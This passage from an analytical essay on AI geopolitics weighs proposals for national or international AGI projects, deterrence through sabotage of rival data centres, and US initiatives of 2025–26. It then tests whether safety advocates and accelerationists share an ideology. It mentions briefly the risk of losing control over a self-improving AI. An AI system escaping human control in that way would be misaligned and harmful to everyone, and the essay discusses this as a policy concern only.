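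The best-developed proposal, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), differs from CERN on this point. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed it in 2023 as a highly secure laboratory that would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Its members would share the benefits and enforce a moratorium on advanced AI development by everyone else, while companies could still make narrower systems.

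This would remove the race that makes a national project dangerous, if the countries that matter joined. Hausenloy and his co-authors acknowledge that they don't address whether such a moratorium is politically feasible. An earlier attempt at international control failed. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority own the world's dangerous nuclear facilities. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were in place. China could raise a similar objection to a laboratory that preserved an American lead. On the American side, Harris and Harris found no national security professional who took cooperation with China on superintelligence seriously.

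| Design | Who owns the models | Who does the work | Secrecy | Safety duties | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | A joint venture of companies and government | Researchers from merged companies | Secure site, vetting, constant monitoring | Nothing specific | Superintelligence before China |
| The Commission | Not stated | Companies with government contracts | Not stated | None | AGI before China |
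| Harris and Harris | A public-private partnership, with shares left open | Companies, under the Energy Department | New remote sites and attacks on rival projects | Power to halt, protected whistleblowers, money for control research | A lasting lead, and superintelligence if people can control it |
| Chessen and Martell | Not stated | A civilian programme with companies and states | Mostly open, with protection for costly models | Safety research and testing | Wide use of AI across society |
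| MAGIC | Member countries | One international laboratory | Very high | A ban on advanced AI development anywhere else | Safe AI with shared benefits |

### How much support there is

Few people have endorsed a government project to build AGI. The 12 commissioners did, but their expertise was in China and trade, and none was a leading figure in either camp. Aschenbrenner did too, though he presented his view as a forecast. Harris and Harris come close to endorsing one, but they say their security recommendations hold whether or not the government starts a project. Chessen and Martell only discuss what to do if there is one.

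Other safety researchers have written about such a project without calling for it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), for instance, considers a scenario in which the government directly controls AGI development, and proposes seven features to make it less dangerous. Researchers can design a safer version of a policy because they expect it, even if they don't want it, so counting such work as support would greatly overstate the convergence.

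Even fewer accelerationists supported a government AGI project. Helberg's argument would appeal to China-hawk accelerationists, but it isn't clear that he was one, and no prominent member of e/acc seems to have endorsed such a project. Feith, who makes the China-hawk case most fully, wants private companies to innovate aggressively under light regulation. There is little sign that the two camps converged on this issue, except that Aschenbrenner combines the concerns of both.

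### Why a project might invite sabotage

Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, called the Commission's proposal a scientific fraud as soon as it appeared. He argued that AGI would be able to improve itself and that nobody knows how to control such a system, so it would threaten the security of whichever country built it. His objection applies to any government that races to AGI, however good its security. Harris and Harris concede that he might be right about control, which is why they want a way to stop.

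The most influential objection came from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Schmidt had chaired the government's AI commission, and Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Wang favored competition with China, and two months earlier he had told Trump in a newspaper advertisement that America must win the AI war.

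"Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that if America openly set out to build a superintelligence, China would have a strong reason to interfere before the project finished. If the project worked, China would be at America's mercy, and if America lost control of the superintelligence, China would suffer along with everyone else. China could start with spying and cyberattacks and go as far as bombing data centres. America would have the same reasons to sabotage a Chinese project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and they think it could keep the peace if both sides understood it. They would combine it with controls on chips and more chipmaking in America. They argue that a national project to win outright would upset this balance.

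Everyone Harris and Harris consulted agreed that a superintelligence cluster would use too much energy to hide, and that splitting it across several sites would expose the links between them to attack. A government AGI project would therefore lack the secrecy that protected the Manhattan Project from interference for several years.

Harris and Harris, who thank Hendrycks for discussing the sabotage argument with them, reply that China would have the same motive if a private company came close to superintelligence, and that a company would be much easier to attack. They think China would wait until an American laboratory had nearly succeeded, then steal the model, wreck the data centre and complete the work in China. If they are right, leaving the work to private companies would not remove the risk of sabotage.

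This is a good argument for protecting the companies but a weaker one for announcing a race. Chinese officials can't be sure what a company with commercial products is building or why, but they would have no doubt about a programme that Congress funded to acquire AGI first. Harris and Harris also propose that the government attack Chinese projects from the beginning, which would give China another reason to retaliate. Yet they relay a point from Hendrycks that favours restraint. An attack on a data centre does lasting damage only to a country that is racing, because that country loses time. A country that isn't racing can keep a copy of its model somewhere safe and wait.

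Deterrence depends on each country noticing when the other is close to superintelligence and being able to stop it. Data centres are easy to see, but a rival could miss a decisive algorithmic advance made inside a site that looked like any other. Fear of sabotage might therefore not prevent a secret project, though it would still be a good reason not to start a public one.

### Accelerationists and state control

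Most accelerationists object to a government project simply because the government would be in charge. Torres found members of e/acc arguing that a market with a thousand competing AGIs would keep a bad one in check, which is nearly the opposite of Aschenbrenner's proposal for a merged laboratory.

Andreessen has said that state control was what he most feared from the Biden administration. In December 2024 he said that officials had told him earlier that year not to fund AI startups, because the government intended to work closely with two or three large companies and control what they did. He said that when he objected that nobody could suppress the mathematics behind AI, they replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War. He cited these conversations as a reason for supporting Trump. This is one side's account of private meetings, but it makes clear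 that he would oppose a merged national laboratory, which would have no room for most of the companies he invests in.

His firm supports some public spending on AI, and asked the Trump administration for an institute that would lend computing power to startups. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, takes a similar position. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he writes that every revolution in information technology brings calls for central management or even public ownership, whether for safety, security, jobs or sharing the wealth. He groups the arguments of safety advocates, China hawks and socialists together and rejects them all.

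### Whether the safety movement produced the idea

Some effective altruists blamed their own movement for the Commission's recommendation. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one wrote that the community had been careless and self-important and had contributed to an arms race. Others replied that a movement isn't responsible for everything its former members write.

The accusers have a reasonable case about Aschenbrenner. He worked on AI safety at OpenAI, and his ideas about superintelligence and losing control came largely from people in the movement. According to one commenter, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, mentored him. His essays also reached people in power, and Ivanka Trump recommended them on social media two months before the Commission reported.

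The link from Aschenbrenner to the commissioners is much less certain. They may well have read him, but nobody has shown that they did, and Ball couldn't tell who had written the recommendation. Harris and Harris say that people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years. The recommendation has little in common with Aschenbrenner's plan beyond the race, and it leaves out nearly everything in the plan that a safety advocate might have contributed, including the chain of command, the tight security and the time for safety work.

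Another criticism in the same discussion is that safety advocates had already made a race more likely by supporting export controls, which on this view were a declaration of hostility. The Commission did recommend an AGI project and export controls in the same list, asking Congress for more staff and money to enforce the controls. But its members had studied China as a rival long before most of Washington had heard of AGI, and would probably have wanted the controls anyway. The safety movement seems to have helped make superintelligence a respectable subject in Washington, which gave the commissioners a goal to race towards, though most safety advocates didn't want a race.

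### The Genesis Mission and the Super Intelligence Force

Congress hasn't created the programme the Commission asked for. Two Trump administration initiatives sound similar, but neither is a project to build AGI.

Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The order directs the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data, train AI models for science on them, and use AI agents to test hypotheses and run experiments. Officials chose the department Harris and Harris had recommended, but for a different purpose, which is to speed up research in fields such as fusion, materials and biotechnology. The AI companies contribute to the mission but still own their most advanced models and develop them separately.

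The Genesis Mission is also smaller in scale. Several leading developers have committed $2.4 billion worth of computing power to it, according to an opinion piece in Townhall. That is less than 1% of the $300 billion that Harris and Harris expected the cloud companies to spend in 2025. The Townhall piece proposes using the mission to cure cancer before Trump leaves office. It also proposes that each developer spend at least 75% of its computing power on serving customers and researchers, so that less would go to AI that builds its own successors. If Trump adopted that suggestion, the mission would draw effort away from superintelligence.

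The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026, has an even more misleading name. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes a task force that will coordinate federal policy and consult companies, consumers and religious groups. Besides Clayton, its members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and Scott Kupor, a former Andreessen Horowitz partner who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026) notes that the Force has no statutory authority. It therefore can't order a company to merge, hand over a model or stop training one.

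Its work so far has been to oversee the voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September. On 3 December members of the Force met the companies and agreed on deadlines. By the end of the month each company is to set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls. The Justice Department has a separate Super Intelligence Task Force to coordinate investigations and lawsuits, as National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains.

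All this leaves the companies doing the work and owning the results. Manhattan Project rhetoric has spread faster than the policy. Rebecca Gibbons argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) that even the rhetoric does harm, because nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

### Public stakes and nationalisation

During 2026 the debate shifted from building a government laboratory to having the government own part of existing ones. In June Trump said the government might take shares in leading AI companies. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes a proposal for OpenAI to donate shares to a public wealth fund, and reports that Bernie Sanders wanted to go further while Anthropic stayed out. OpenAI had reportedly discussed a 5% stake, and when *TIME* asked Trump that autumn about investing in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might",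 according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

At the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking, a 5% stake would be worth $70 billion. It might bring no control. Trump's model is the government's stake of about 9.9% in the chipmaker Intel, which came without a board seat. For a safety advocate, such a stake in OpenAI could be worse than none, because the government would earn more if the company grew faster and would have no extra power to slow it down.

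In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Spencer Ackerman (2026), a left-wing national security journalist, wants the government to take over the AI companies completely. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs shouldn't control while people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives are at stake. He harshly criticizes Anthropic's suggestion that regulators should block a model that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, which he takes as permission to harm up to 50. Ackerman and Aschenbrenner both think AI is too dangerous to leave to chief executives, and they make the same comparison to weapons. But Ackerman wants to take power away from the companies' owners, while Aschenbrenner wants their best researchers in one place so that America can win.

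Nationalising the AI laboratories would give the government the power to stop AGI development, a power Yudkowsky wants somebody to have. But it wouldn't make the government want to stop, and Trump would probably tell the laboratories to work faster if he controlled them.

The companies' leaders have asked for something in between. In his second essay on pacing, Amodei proposed letting the government block the training or release of a model, and said companies should wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that Sacks dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture" because large companies could afford to comply with the rules and startups couldn't. On the same day as Amodei's essay, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British proposal for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI,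 which would not create an international laboratory. The Commission had asked Congress to fund a race without limiting how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Sam Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for a shared limit of that kind, with each company proving its safeguards before going further.

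## What agreement on policy can show about ideology

Agreement on a policy is evidence that two groups share an ideology only if they would be less likely to agree without it. Communists and conservatives both want clean drinking water, but so does everyone else, so their agreement isn't evidence that they have anything else in common. Support for chip controls is less universal, so agreement on them may be some evidence of a shared ideology, depending on how widespread that support is.

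### How much one agreement is worth

A worked example makes the reasoning easier to follow. The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them.

Suppose a reader gives the shared-ideology thesis a 50% chance of being true. Suppose also that members of both camps would support some policy with 80% probability if the thesis is true, and 60% if it is false, because people can have other reasons to support the policy. In 200 possible worlds, the camps would agree in 80 of the 100 where the thesis is true and 60 of the 100 where it is false. The thesis is true in 80 of those 140 worlds with agreement, so learning that the camps agree should raise the reader's confidence from 50% to about 57%.

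The reader then learns that one camp is deeply split over the policy, as accelerationists are over chips. Suppose the chance of such a split is 30% if the thesis is true and 60% if it is false. A split then occurs in 24 of the 80 worlds where the thesis is true and the camps agree, and in 36 of the 60 where it is false and they agree. The thesis is true in 24 of the 60 worlds with a split, so the reader's confidence falls to 40%, lower than it was at the start.

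Torres could fairly dispute the figure of 0.3. People who share an ideology also quarrel, and a split might be just as likely among them as among people who don't share one. If both chances were 0.6, the split would leave the reader's estimate at 57%. How far the split should move that estimate depends on the ratio between the two chances, and people who disagree about the thesis will mostly disagree about that ratio.

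### Four agreements are not four pieces of evidence

The four issues overlap, so agreement on all of them should raise the reader's confidence to less than the 76% or so it would reach if each counted as much as in the example. Someone who believes that AI will decide military power and that China is a dangerous rival will probably support chip controls and use the race argument, and may consider a government AGI project. Anyone who knew about the first of these positions could have guessed the others, so counting each one separately would count the same evidence more than once.

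The agreement and the split over chips also overlap. Some accelerationists side with the safety advocates on chip controls, while others side with Sacks. A reader who knows that some accelerationists support the controls will be less surprised to learn that others don't. The example treated the two facts as independent, so it probably exaggerated how much the split should lower the reader's confidence.

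Selection is also a problem, because a critic who looks for policies on which the camps agree will find some among so many. A full count would include pauses, state regulation and open models, all of which the camps have fought over.

Finally, "the thesis is false" covers several possibilities. The figure of 0.6 combines all the other ways members of both camps could come to support the same policy, and social scientists and legal scholars have studied several of them.

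### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, where he reviewed proposed federal regulations. He expected to teach regulators some economics and save businesses from expensive rules, but some businesses were afraid he would succeed. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he explained why, using the example of laws that closed bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell illegal alcohol without legal competition.

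Yandle wrote in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that bootleggers usually care about the details of a rule rather than its purpose. Baptists might have supported a ban on Sunday drinking, but bootleggers would not, since they wanted less competition, not less drinking. His best modern example is a 1977 change to the Clean Air Act that required all new coal-fired power plants to install expensive scrubbers, even those burning clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated. Eastern producers of dirty coal did too, because the rule took away the advantage of cleaner western coal.

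If an alliance in AI policy is of this kind, the company should lose interest in any version of the policy that serves the public purpose without increasing its profits. For example, supervised renting of American chips might make AI safer but would help Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Anthropic calls renting a loophole, as a company protecting its profits would. But Feith, who wasn't speaking for a company that competes with Chinese developers, calls it a loophole too, so Anthropic's motive can't be inferred from its position.

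Yandle's theory works better for companies than for writers and activists, most of whom have little to gain. An accelerationist who wants America to win and a safety advocate who wants time for caution may both be sincere, which would make both of them Baptists. The theory is also about the demand for restrictions, so it fits chip controls better than faster permits. Yandle remarks that bootleggers and Baptists seem to be "everywhere" once someone has learned the theory. That is a reason for caution, because almost any alliance includes someone who profits from it, and only the details can show whether the profit explains the support.

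### Agreement without a shared theory

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes alliances in which everyone can be sincere. In his lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), he argues that judges who disagree about basic values can decide cases together by making "incompletely theorized agreements", in which they accept a result and a modest reason for it but leave the deeper reasons open. Similarly, people may support the same law protecting endangered species because they feel a duty to nature, because the species keep ecosystems stable, or because an obscure plant might contain a medicine. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), a law review article, he adds that when judges disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular.

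In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) applied this idea to a different pair of camps in AI policy, people who study present harms such as algorithmic bias and people who worry about much more powerful AI in the future. They thought the two could agree on limits to military AI, norms for publishing research that others might misuse, and measures against AI-generated disinformation. They noted that activists, lawyers and organisations such as the Future of Life Institute had worked together for years on military AI.

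That joint work counts against treating agreement on policy as a sign of a shared ideology. Torres's map of ideologies places AI ethics far from both camps. If groups that far apart can campaign together for years, safety advocates and accelerationists could agree on chip controls without having related ideologies. This is a reason to raise the figure of 0.6 in the worked example.

Incompletely theorized agreements are also fragile. Stix and Maas call them a stopgap and warn that because the parties never examined their disagreements, neither knows where the agreement ends, and it may break down suddenly when a new question comes up. Such an alliance should therefore last until the parties have to decide something that depends on their reasons for agreeing, such as whether America should use a lead over China to slow down.

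Sunstein's account also has limits here. Judges have to decide the cases in front of them, but advocates can choose which bills to support, so joining a campaign is better evidence of a person's beliefs than joining a ruling. People who share an ideology may leave their reasons unstated because they take them for granted. Conflicting reasons therefore help to distinguish the accounts in a way that unstated reasons don't.

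### Layers of belief

The political scientist Paul Sabatier studied how rival groups fight over a policy for ten years or more. In a chapter of *Theories of the Policy Process* (2007), he and Christopher Weible divide beliefs into three layers:

- Deep core beliefs concern human nature, basic values such as liberty and equality, and the proper roles of government and markets. People mostly acquire them in childhood and carry them into every subject.
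- Policy core beliefs apply those values to one field, such as water policy in California. They include views about how serious its problems are and who should solve them.
- Secondary beliefs concern narrow matters, such as the rules of one programme or the cause of a problem in one place.

People who share policy core beliefs and coordinate their work form an "advocacy coalition". Rivals can agree on a narrow measure. In the Lake Tahoe basin, for example, people who want to build on the land and people who want to preserve it might both support limits on building on steep slopes where erosion is severe. On this account, agreement on one measure is weak evidence of shared deeper beliefs, much weaker than many years of coordination across a whole policy field.

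Safety advocates and accelerationists have not coordinated in this way on AI. They disagree about how dangerous it is and whether the government should restrain it, both of which are policy core beliefs in Sabatier and Weible's sense. That makes them rival coalitions, but rival coalitions can share a deep core. Sabatier and Weible give the example of conservatives who generally prefer markets but accept a large role for government in controlling water pollution, because they think markets fail there, and who are still conservatives. Torres says much the same about safety advocates who dislike regulation in general but want it for AGI.

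Sabatier and Weible also describe a "devil shift", in which people see their opponents as more wicked and more powerful than they are. The bitterness of a quarrel is therefore a poor measure of how much the two sides' ideologies differ. Neither Sacks's talk of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" nor an agreement on policy would show how much he and the doomers have in common.

These layers may be less useful in a new field. In *New issues on the agenda*, Ingold, Wiget and colleagues (2023) compare four issues in Swiss politics, including fracking and food waste. When an issue creates its own field, they expect people to have less settled beliefs and to work with supporters of the same policy instrument about as readily as with people who share their core beliefs. They note that some researchers call such alliances "coalitions of convenience". When an older field absorbs the issue, Ingold and colleagues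 expect the established groups and beliefs to matter more.

Regulating AGI is a new issue, but chip controls and data centres became part of older arguments about exports to China and energy permits. Safety advocates and accelerationists may therefore appear to converge on chip controls and data centres when each is joining a coalition that already existed.

### One shared belief about the facts

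A narrower explanation, which doesn't require a coalition, is that both camps may simply believe AI will be very powerful. That belief would make both care about who has chips and electricity, even if they wanted entirely different things from AI.

Brennan reasons in this way about the quarrel between Torres and the longtermists. Whether someone worries more about AI or climate change depends on whether they think AI might wipe out humanity within 30 years. Brennan says philosophy "doesn't really enter into it". That goes a little too far, since people also need values to decide what to do about a danger, but factual beliefs can explain a lot of what people pay attention to.

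If this account is right, people who become convinced that AI is powerful should start to care about the same policies, whatever their background. This seems to have happened in the White House in 2026, when Mythos Preview led officials to consider reviewing new models. They probably changed their minds because of what the model could do, not because they had adopted transhumanist beliefs. By the same account, people who doubt that AI will be so powerful should treat chips as ordinary goods, as Huang does.

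The belief that AI will transform the world can't explain which side people take. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both hold it, but Yudkowsky wants to ban the development of advanced AI and Andreessen wants to speed it up. An explanation of why they might support the same policy also has to include something about China, profit or values.

Belief in very powerful AI is too widely held to define an ideology that explains why safety advocates and accelerationists in particular agree. A defender of the shared-ideology thesis could argue that the belief is part of the ideology, since singularitarians held it long before most other people did. But if the belief alone makes someone a member, the ideology also includes President Trump and Spencer Ackerman, who wants to nationalise the AI companies.

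| Account | What the allies share | Where they should agree | Where agreement should end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared ideology | Hopes for AGI and the far future | On many subjects, including some outside AI | At the size of the risk from AGI |
| Bootleggers and Baptists | A rule that suits both | On details that are profitable for one of them | When a change to the rule removes the profit |
| Incompletely theorized agreement | The policy and perhaps a modest reason for it | On particular policies, for different reasons | When a new question depends on those reasons |
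| Advocacy coalitions | Core beliefs about a field, if they belong to one coalition | Across the field for years, or on narrow matters if they are rivals | For rivals, at the field's central questions |
| Shared factual belief | The expectation that AI will be very powerful | On which policies matter | When values or estimates of risk decide the answer |

Several of these accounts can be true at once. A company may profit from a rule that its allies support for conflicting reasons, and all of them may expect AI to be powerful. The accounts show how often people could agree without a shared ideology, but they don't rule one out.

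### Two checks, and the 42 to 2 vote

Two checks help to estimate how strongly an agreement on policy supports critics' claim that the two camps share an ideology. The first is whether many people outside both camps hold the same position. If they do, the position evidently doesn't require the ideology, and the chance that the camps would agree without it must be fairly high. The second is whether each camp generally holds the position. If only some members do, the agreement is between parts of the two camps, and critics have to explain why the other members took the opposite position.

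Safety advocates and China-hawk accelerationists both had reasons to welcome the House Foreign Affairs Committee's 42 to 2 vote for the AI Overwatch Act in January 2026.

People outside both camps also supported limits on AI chip sales to China, for reasons that don't depend on a view about AGI. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026), Brian Mast called the chips "the cutting edge of warfare" and complained that Nvidia wanted to sell them to Alibaba and Tencent, which he described as Chinese military companies. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China and co-sponsored the bill, talked about economic growth and military power in the committee's *House Committee Passes Legislation Protecting American Technology* (2026). FDD Action, a hawkish foreign policy group, had asked members to support the bill in *Support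 AI Overwatch Act, Other Key National Security Bills at HFAC Markup* (2026).

The position was not new either. According to Lawfare, both parties had agreed for years that America should restrict China's access to the best AI chips, until the Trump administration upended that consensus. The vote looks more like an attempt to restore the old policy than the work of safety advocates or accelerationists.

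The committee made something close to an incompletely theorized agreement. Democrats supported the bill after it gained an amendment barring sales of the chips to China and other adversaries for two years, according to the Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove's *Mast bill to expand chips oversight advances in House* (2026). The members agreed on what to do but split along party lines over a statement that selling H200s to China endangered national security. Allison Mollenkamp of CQ-Roll Call reported that on the same day they voted 47 to 0 for a bill that would commission a report on China's AI capabilities without committing anyone to a policy on chips.

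The second check gives a mixed result. Safety advocates mostly favoured chip controls, though some thought they would make a treaty harder to reach. Accelerationists were divided, and Sacks was the bill's best-known opponent. Opposition also came from outside accelerationism. Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) names Laura Loomer, a far-right activist and Trump ally, as another opponent.

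With so much support from outsiders, the chance that members of both camps would back the bill without a shared ideology is probably higher than the example's 0.6. If it were 0.75, agreement would raise a reader's confidence from 50% to only about 52%. The large majority therefore makes the vote less useful to the critics, though it doesn't count against the thesis, because members of one ideological family can join a majority like anyone else.

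The checks have weaknesses. Neither camp has a membership list, so nobody can say what share of accelerationists supported the bill. One of the camps may also have persuaded outsiders to adopt a position, in which case their support isn't fully independent. People with ties to the safety movement argued for chip controls before 2022, but there is no sign of that influence in Mast's and Moolenaar's reasons.

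### If the thesis isn't about policy

The best defence of the shared-ideology thesis is that it concerns where the two camps came from and what they hope AGI will make possible, not their views on export licences or building permits. People with the same origins and hopes can still disagree about how to achieve what they hope for, just as Stalin and Trotsky, both Marxists, disagreed bitterly about policy.

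Torres's essay in Truthdig supports this reading. Torres writes that if the two camps settled their disagreement about the risk, they would head into the "utopian sunset" together. Verdon partly agrees. He said in a 2023 interview that effective altruism and e/acc "align on quite a few things" and that both care about civilisation and the benefit of all, but that they are trying to maximise different things.

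This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a fight over Nvidia's exports refutes the thesis. But if disagreement over policy can't count against the thesis, agreement can't count for it. In the worked example, the camps disagree in 20 of the 100 worlds where the thesis is true and in 40 of the 100 where it is false, so disagreement would lower the reader's confidence from 50% to 33%. A critic who says disagreement should leave it at 50% is assuming that the camps are equally likely to disagree whether or not the thesis is true. They would then also be equally likely to agree either way, so agreement should leave it at 50% too.

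A defender of the thesis who gives up the evidence from policy needs to say what other evidence could count against it. Evidence against the claim about ancestry would have to concern the people who came after the founders. If a survey found that most people now working on AI safety came from computer science or national security and had never taken longtermism seriously, the claim would still be true of the founders but would explain much less about the movement today.

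Torres's claim about aims is easier to test, because it implies a prediction about what would happen if the disagreement about risk disappeared. Someone could ask safety advocates whether they would want AGI built if they were convinced it was safe. If Torres is right, most should say yes. Many might say no, perhaps because AGI would still concentrate power or leave people without useful work, and that would be strong evidence against a common aim. Yudkowsky's answer would probably support Torres, even though he wants a ban, because he objects to unsafe AGI and, by Brennan's account, shares Andreessen's hopes for space.

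The opposite question for accelerationists is whether they would stop if they were convinced that AGI would probably kill everyone. If they would, the two camps disagree mainly about the facts, as Torres says. If some would continue, the camps disagree about what is worth preserving. The question matters because Verdon and a colleague have written that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". Torres replies that most transhumanists have no such allegiance either and that prominent longtermists also want humanity to become posthuman. But a person can want that and still object to AGI killing everyone alive today.

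It would help to ask China hawks and AI ethicists similar questions for comparison. The most informative beliefs would be those common in both camps and rare elsewhere, such as MacAskill's view that a flourishing civilisation twice as large would be twice as good. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the chance of finding such a belief widespread in both camps is 0.5 if the thesis is true and 0.1 if false. Finding it would raise a reader's confidence in the thesis from 50% to about 83%, far more than agreement on chip controls could. Failing to find it would lower their confidence to about 36%.

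Policies outside AI could serve the same purpose. Torres says both camps favour population growth and settling space, which China hawks have no particular reason to care about. If safety groups and accelerationists both campaigned for these causes while their allies on chip policy ignored them, policy would support the thesis much better than it does now. If most safety groups took no interest, a defender could keep the thesis by answering that those groups were never really part of the ideology, but it would then no longer apply to most of the safety camp.
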